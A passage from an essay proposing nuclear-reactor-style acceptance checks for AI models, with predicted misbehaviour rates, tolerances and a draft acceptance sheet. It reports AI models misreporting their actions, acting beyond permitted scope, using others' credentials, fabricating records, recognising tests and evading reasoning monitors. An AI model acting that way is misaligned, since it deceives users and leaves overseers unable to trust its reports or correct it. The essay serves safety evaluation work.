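The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly asking the real model. It requires access to the model's weights, a reliable judge of harm, and an unsafe model that can produce every harmful answer the real one might give. The method could also supply better values of p for the forecasts of Jones and colleagues. Angell and colleagues tried this by using 30% of a set of reworded questions to predict the worst of the other 70%. The results were good, but this extends the forecast by a factor of only about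 two.

Their rewordings also show that a forecast depends heavily on the exact queries in the test. Mildly rewording one question about spreading prejudice raised the chance of a harmful answer from about 1 in a million to 19%.

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), Dorman, Gillman and colleagues adapt methods that physicists use to simulate unlikely events. They generated 8 million texts to study completions that they estimate occur once in a hundred trillion. According to Angell and colleagues, the experiments mainly concerned the readability of texts from a small story-writing model, so they don't show how well the method would work for harmful behaviour. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a search through a model's activations for inputs that lead to a rare output. The search requires access to the model's internals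 and covers only single-token outputs.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses only a model's replies, so outsiders can apply it to commercial models. The software generates random queries, keeps the ones with the worst replies, and searches for similar queries with still worse replies. To estimate the probability of a reply that reaches the target, it multiplies the share of queries kept in each round by the share of the last group that reaches the target. If it keeps one query in ten in each of two rounds and 30% of the last group reach the target, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%. With as few as 200 queries, the researchers estimated how often 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, would produce extremely long replies.

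The software builds those queries by stringing together tokens from another model's vocabulary, and few real users would write anything like them. Eshra and colleagues say the results allow a controlled comparison between models but do not estimate how often the behaviour will occur after release.

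## What an acceptance check for AI would need

A reactor's startup test depends on more than an accurate prediction. It works because eight conditions hold at once:

1. The designers fix the prediction in writing before anyone takes the measurement.
2. The prediction comes from a model that is separate from the system under test.
3. The plant's safety argument uses the quantity that the operators measure.
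4. The tolerance follows from that argument.
5. The measurement error is smaller than the tolerance.
6. Results from the test carry over to normal operation.
7. The designers know which cores their predictions are valid for.
8. A written rule tells the operators what to do after a miss.

AI developers already meet some of these conditions, but not all eight for any one quantity.

### Keeping the prediction separate from the model

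Committing to a prediction in writing is easy, and OpenAI did it for both GPT-4 and GPT-5.4. Keeping test results from influencing training is harder. In *nostalgebraist's shortform*, the blogger discusses a safety report whose developer tested many snapshots of a model during training and used the results to guide the rest of the training. If the developer keeps training until a snapshot passes and then releases it, the released model is certain to pass, so the pass is weak evidence of good behaviour.

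Testing many snapshots also makes it more likely that a bad one will pass by luck. Suppose a snapshot that ought to fail has a 10% chance of passing because the test is noisy. If the developer tests 20 such snapshots independently, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The developer can avoid this by holding some tests back and running them once, on the final model.

An outsider could also keep a copy of the prediction. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements giving four outside assessors (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems as their work requires. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, objects that this falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. That access would still let an assessor hold a sealed list of predictions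 and compare it with the original results, much as an NRC inspector checked the boron records at Calvert Cliffs.

Scaling laws meet the second condition because they predict a large model's loss from separate, smaller models. Deployment Simulation runs the finished model, so it does not meet the condition.

### From a safety argument to a tolerance

In other industries, a safety case connects measurements to safety. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A model's training loss is harder to use in such an argument than a misbehaviour rate, because nobody can calculate from a loss of 1.52 whether the model could help someone attack a power grid.

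In an invented example, a developer expects its coding agents to carry out 10 million tasks a month. It decides that at most 500 serious unauthorised actions a month may get past its monitors, which stop 90% of them. The highest acceptable rate r then follows from:

10,000,000 × r × (1 − 0.90) = 500

This gives r = 0.0005, or 50 per 100,000 tasks. If the monitors stopped only 80%, the limit would fall to 25 per 100,000. The safety argument needs a second measured quantity, as it did for Kewaunee's shutdown margin, where the 10% allowance for weak rods made sense only together with the 3,090 pcm that the rods had to offset.

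The 500 is the hardest number to justify. It might be reasonable for deleted files, but not for an action that could kill thousands of people. Anthropic suggests in its sketches of AI safety cases that a safety case should ideally end in a bound on the probability of catastrophe. Nobody can get such a bound by counting ordinary failures, so limits like the one above cover only harms that are frequent enough to count.

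The developer must also measure the rate accurately enough. If the true rate is 20 per 100,000 tasks, a tolerance of 1.5 allows measured rates from 13 to 30. A sample of 50,000 tasks, slightly smaller than OpenAI's for GPT-6 Astra, could easily give anything from 8 to 34. With 200,000 tasks, the measured rate would usually fall between about 14 and 27, within the tolerance.

### Carrying a result over to use

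OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that could work on one problem for a long time. When a limited group of staff began using it, they saw failures that OpenAI's pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access.

The pre-release tests had missed the problem, but it came to light at an intermediate stage, before the public used the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) now describes three stages: research in isolated environments, use by employees, and use by outsiders. A model needs a safety review to move to the next stage. These stages resemble the power ranges in the ISO standard, except that the standard requires a predicted value for every comparison.

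OpenAI has also used something like a low-power test during training. In August 2026 it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it trained and tested at a smaller scale, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It wanted to assess the model's behaviour and validate the safeguards before continuing. If OpenAI had used the smaller runs to predict the large run's misbehaviour rates, it could have tested that prediction too.

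The range of validity is a bigger obstacle. A plant that wants to skip its rod worth measurement under STAR must show that the new core resembles the old ones, sometimes to within 2%. A developer could set similar conditions, such as the same training method, at most ten times the compute of the last model, and conversations no more than three months old. But OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that evidence that established confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

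A small update to an existing model is comparable to a reload. A new flagship model, trained from scratch with a new kind of reinforcement learning, is more like a plant's first core, which the reload standards don't cover. Developers would do better to try an acceptance check on updates first, because they can build a record of predictions on models that differ only slightly.

### What current rules ask for

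Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's framework requires the company to forecast a new model's test results numerically, or to respond when such a forecast is wrong. Both rely mainly on fixed capability limits.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, lists capabilities that call for stronger protection, including the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic recommends that any developer whose models have this ability present a strong argument that the models won't make catastrophic harm by individuals or small teams significantly more likely. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

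Earlier versions of the policy came closer to requiring a prediction. The first version's testing rules set a sixfold buffer to keep current models a safe distance from a dangerous capability. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this with "informal estimates" of how further scaling and research would affect results on the same tests. It said the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict how large the buffer should be. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports must cover the evidence about each model, the protections and the remaining risk, but they are not required to include a forecast. Since each report also reviews past decisions, it could easily include a comparison of old forecasts with new results.

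The policy comes closest to comparing measured with predicted values in its threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic will also consider it crossed if AI progress reaches double both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI, and automation is a plausible cause. In Anthropic's hypothetical example, effective compute (which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware) normally grows ninefold in a year, so double the rate would mean 81-fold growth. The policy doesn't state the rate Anthropic actually expects, so an outsider can't check the comparison.

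In July, Anthropic also ruled that the threshold is not crossed if AI greatly speeds up research while other factors slow it down by as much. It reasoned that the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration, and that a steady overall pace may stay steady. But the overall pace is a poor check of the company's understanding, because large errors in predicting the speedup and the slowdown can cancel, as the errors for Kewaunee's rod banks did.

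Crossing a threshold does not always stop development. Anthropic's policy commits it to delays in two cases. If the company clearly leads its competitors, it will delay until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained or until it loses the lead. It will also delay if all competitors with highly capable models have strong protections that it has yet to match. Anthropic says it may pause in other cases. The policy's safety roadmap sets public goals for the company's own work, but GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that these are not hard commitments.

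OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities. A High model could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm and must have sufficient safeguards before release. A Critical model could create new ways of causing severe harm and also needs safeguards during development. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

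OpenAI's guidelines of 29 September 2026, "Towards safety cases for frontier AI training", are more useful on how to respond. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that block a run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers should each be able to veto a training run, and that a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. These rules call for a response to incidents, while a reactor's rules also require one when a result is harmless but unexpected. OpenAI's guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, and the company calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" that will be hard to make as rigorous as those for nuclear power.

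The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI does call for a forecast. Developers who sign it estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have already reached, and they can give a range of dates or a probability distribution. The forecast helps them prepare safeguards in time, but it predicts a date for a whole category of models, so nobody can compare it with a particular model's score. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices meet the code and a Californian law. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which has fixed levels, remains the foundation.

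A newer proposal would base a limit on something developers can predict well. On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before crossing each one. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that perplexity would be one of the measures. Perplexity is another way to express the loss L:

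perplexity = e^L

A loss of 1.52 gives a perplexity of about 4.6, meaning the model is on average as uncertain as if choosing between 4.6 equally likely tokens. Because scaling laws predict the loss, a developer could estimate before training whether a run would cross the limit, then compare the estimate with the result.

Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a measure. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity values and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published values on internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games nearly tripled when OpenAI changed two settings around the model, which does not affect the training loss.

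### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model had become worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It was less honest about which actions it had taken, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools when that might be unsafe.

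Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and on reporting its work. None of the press accounts gives a number for the bar. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* says the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which it does not name. As far as the public record shows, OpenAI compared the model with the previous one and made a judgement. It reported no missed forecast or breached numerical limit.

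Comparing a new model with its predecessor is a sensible minimum, but it can let standards slip. If each new model misbehaved 10% more often than the last and the company accepted it as "similar", the rate of misbehaviour would double within about eight releases. The comparison is also weak if the predecessor behaved badly. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes that the UK's AI Security Institute had found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, so matching GPT-6 Astra on staying within scope would not have been a demanding standard.

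Mint also reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" when a task became difficult, and that OpenAI had to choose between persistence and the risk of unauthorised behaviour. A developer who knows about that trade-off could try to predict its size. Suppose, with invented figures, the team predicted that new training would halve the number of abandoned tasks and raise unauthorised actions by 25%. If the measured rise was 25%, the model might still be too risky to release, but the result would confirm the team's understanding. If unauthorised actions tripled instead, the team would need to look for another cause before training the next model.

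That next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. According to OpenAI's safety report, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. So the model OpenAI shelved and the one it released were both less forthcoming than GPT-6 Astra in some way. The change in GPT-6.2 may have been smaller or less serious, but without a published limit, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI applied the same standard to both.

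### A draft acceptance sheet

The sheet below is for a hypothetical model and uses illustrative numbers. A result outside the review tolerance would require a written explanation before the model moves to the next stage of use. A result outside the acceptance limit would keep the model at its current stage until the developer resolved the problem. The last column gives the first step in each case.

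| Quantity | Predicted value | Review tolerance | Acceptance limit | Action on a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final training loss on unseen code | 1.52 | 1.49 to 1.55 | At least 1.46 | Review: check the training run and the scaling law. Limit: strengthen safeguards before staff use the model |
| Score on a fixed set of hacking tasks, with a stated harness and effort setting | 40% | 32% to 48% | At most 60% | Review: repeat with a second harness. Limit: upgrade security |
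| Lies about tools, per 100,000 chat replies | 100 | 67 to 150 | At most 300 | Review: compare the simulation with the real software. Limit: retrain |
| Serious unauthorised actions, per 100,000 agent tasks | 20 | 13 to 30 | At most 50 | Review: read every flagged task. Limit: retrain or remove tools |
| Share of those actions that monitors stop | 94% | 92% to 96% | At least 90% | Review: check what the monitors missed. Limit: restrict the agents |
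| Simulated agent tasks in which the model's reasoning mentions a test | 3% | 2% to 4.5% | At most 5% | Review: find the clues that gave the test away. Limit: discard the simulated results |
| Chance of a dangerous answer to the worst of 100,000 queries | 0.1% | 0.01% to 1% | At most 5% | Review: look for an unfamiliar kind of query. Limit: strengthen filters and test with new queries |

The acceptance limits on unauthorised actions and on the monitors come from the earlier calculation. If both were exactly at their limits, 500 serious actions a month would get past the monitors, compared with 120 if both were at their predicted values.

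The first limit is a minimum because a lower loss means a more capable model, and the developer may have built its safeguards for a weaker one. Developers can already predict the loss and set a tolerance for it, though a tolerance as tight as 0.03 would require many well-tuned small runs. The limit would have to come from an agreement like the one OpenAI proposed in November.

The hacking score is predictable only if similar scores have risen smoothly with scale, as they did on fewer than half of the 46 benchmarks discussed earlier. To set the limit, someone has to translate a definition written in words, such as OpenAI's Critical level, into a score.

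OpenAI could already fill in the predicted rate of lying about tools, because Deployment Simulation produces that figure. A tolerance of 1.5 would be too tight for a true review criterion, since nine of the 20 predictions for GPT-5.4 fell outside it. The simulations of coding agents could also supply a predicted rate for unauthorised actions, and OpenAI's staff could provide the first real measurement.

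A developer can measure how often its monitors catch bad actions by planting known ones among ordinary actions. With 1,000 planted actions, chance would shift the measured rate by about 1.5 percentage points either way. But planted actions may be easier to spot than real ones, and the monitors' success also depends on the new model. OpenAI found that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its reasoning.

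Developers already measure how often a model's reasoning mentions a test. On simulated programming work, GPT-6 Astra's rate was 9.6%, which would have exceeded the 5% limit. The forecast for the worst query is possible as long as the test queries and the later ones come from the same source, because 86% of the forecasts Jones and colleagues made at about this scale were within a factor of ten.

A developer could make most of the predictions today, though some would be poor, but would have to choose most of the acceptance limits by judgement. Reactor operators are in a better position because their safety analysis sets limits that don't depend on the prediction.

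### Would fixed limits be enough?

Someone might argue that the check should keep the limits and drop the predictions. An inaccurate forecast doesn't by itself harm people the way an unsafe model does, and limits are easier to explain and enforce. A rule that punished inaccurate predictions would also tempt developers to make vague ones, or to train the model until it matched the forecast. It would fail a model that turned out safer than expected, with no obvious benefit to anyone.

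A result within the limits but far from the prediction still shows that the developer's model of the system is wrong, and the developer relies on that model for things it hasn't tested. For example, the measured rate of calculator hacking for GPT-5.4 was only 35 per 100,000 replies. That would pass a limit like the 300 in the sheet, so a fixed limit would have given the researchers no reason to investigate. But the rate was 21 times the prediction, and the search for a cause led them to suspect that they had run the simulation through the wrong software. The simulated surroundings were also behind most of the other large errors.

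A result that is better than predicted can be as informative as one that is worse. A developer who had set only an upper limit on serious misconduct would record the fall from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra as a pass. A developer who had predicted little change would ask whether the monitor had become less sensitive.

Forecasts also give a developer time to prepare. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that Astra might have critical cybersecurity capabilities. Help Net Security reports that, nearly two weeks later, a significant number of Astra-related workloads were still on hold until OpenAI could upgrade the environments they ran in. A forecast made before training might have let OpenAI make some of those upgrades earlier.

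A miss is strong evidence of a fault only if misses are rare when nothing is wrong. Suppose a developer with a faulty understanding of its model misses the tolerance 60% of the time. If a developer with a sound understanding misses it 5% of the time, a miss multiplies the odds of a fault by 12. If the sound developer misses it 45% of the time, which is the share of GPT-5.4 predictions that were off by more than 1.5, a miss multiplies the odds by only 1.3 and is hardly worth investigating.

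Predictions of AI behaviour are still too inaccurate to replace fixed limits, and a strict rule for every missed prediction would mostly produce false alarms. Developers could start with wide tolerances and tighten them as the predictions become more accurate. Predictions of training loss may already be accurate enough for a miss to indicate a real problem.

### Models that recognise a test

A reactor core behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, but an AI model may not. OpenAI acknowledges that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. A model could match every prediction during testing and behave differently afterwards.

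The possible size of the error depends on how often the model recognises the test. Suppose it never misbehaves when it recognises one and behaves normally when it doesn't. If it recognises a share f of the test tasks, then:

measured rate = (1 − f) × real rate

If a model recognizes 10% of the tests and never misbehaves in those, the measured rate of misbehavior is 10% too low, which is well within a tolerance of a factor of 1.5. The error reaches that factor when the model recognizes a third of the tests. When asked, GPT-5.2 could identify tests for scheming 99.99% of the time, so in the worst case the rate measured in those tests would be a ten-thousandth of the real rate.

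The sheet's limit of 5% is stricter than one third because a model's reasoning may show only some of the cases in which it recognises a test. If it showed one case in six, an observed 5% would mean a true share of 30% and an error factor of about 1.4. The formula also assumes that the model recognises tempting tasks no more often than dull ones. If the best opportunities to misbehave look most like tests, the measured rate could be far too low even when f is small.

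Comparing the same behaviour in tests and in real use gives direct evidence of how well the tests predict it. OpenAI compared how models responded to warnings and found that those which often reason about how they are being graded respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what most people would fear. Its experiments suggest that the gap depends partly on how the model interprets the test. For instance, a model that takes a task for a test of skill might ignore a warning in order to finish. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests could still rank models, but they did not give the accurate rates that an acceptance limit needs.

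A developer could also vary how often the model recognises the test. It could run the same tasks with obvious clues, subtle clues and none, or adjust the model's activations along a direction linked to recognising tests, as researchers do with persona vectors. Suppose the model recognises the test in 40% of tasks and misbehaves in 12 per 100,000, but with fewer clues recognises it in 20% and misbehaves in 16 per 100,000. The formula then gives a rate of 20 per 100,000 without any recognition. A misbehaviour rate that stayed the same as recognition changed would be good evidence that recognition was not causing the result.

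Such an experiment needs a measure of recognition that doesn't rely on the model's written reasoning. OpenAI already runs classifiers on its models' activations to look for signs of misconduct at every token, according to Help Net Security. A similar classifier might detect recognition that is absent from that reasoning, but researchers would first have to show that it works on cases where they know whether recognition occurred.

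Apollo Research's work at OpenAI addresses a more serious version of the objection, that a model may secretly work against its developer. Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The third claim is valuable because it concerns real work, but it depends on the fourth. If a model can hide its reasoning, a clean record may only mean that the monitors missed the attempts.

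Even with perfect monitors, a clean record covers only the situations that came up. If staff gave a model a million tasks and it never tried to misbehave, the true rate of attempts would probably be below 3 in a million for tasks like those. A model that misbehaved only when it had a rare chance to do great damage could pass this check and every stage of a gradual release.

OpenAI gives AI agents a large amount of computing power to invent situations in which a model might misbehave, watch what it does and adjust the next attempt. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. However, a capable model may recognise that the situations are artificial, and OpenAI can't wait for real ones to happen to compare how the model behaves.
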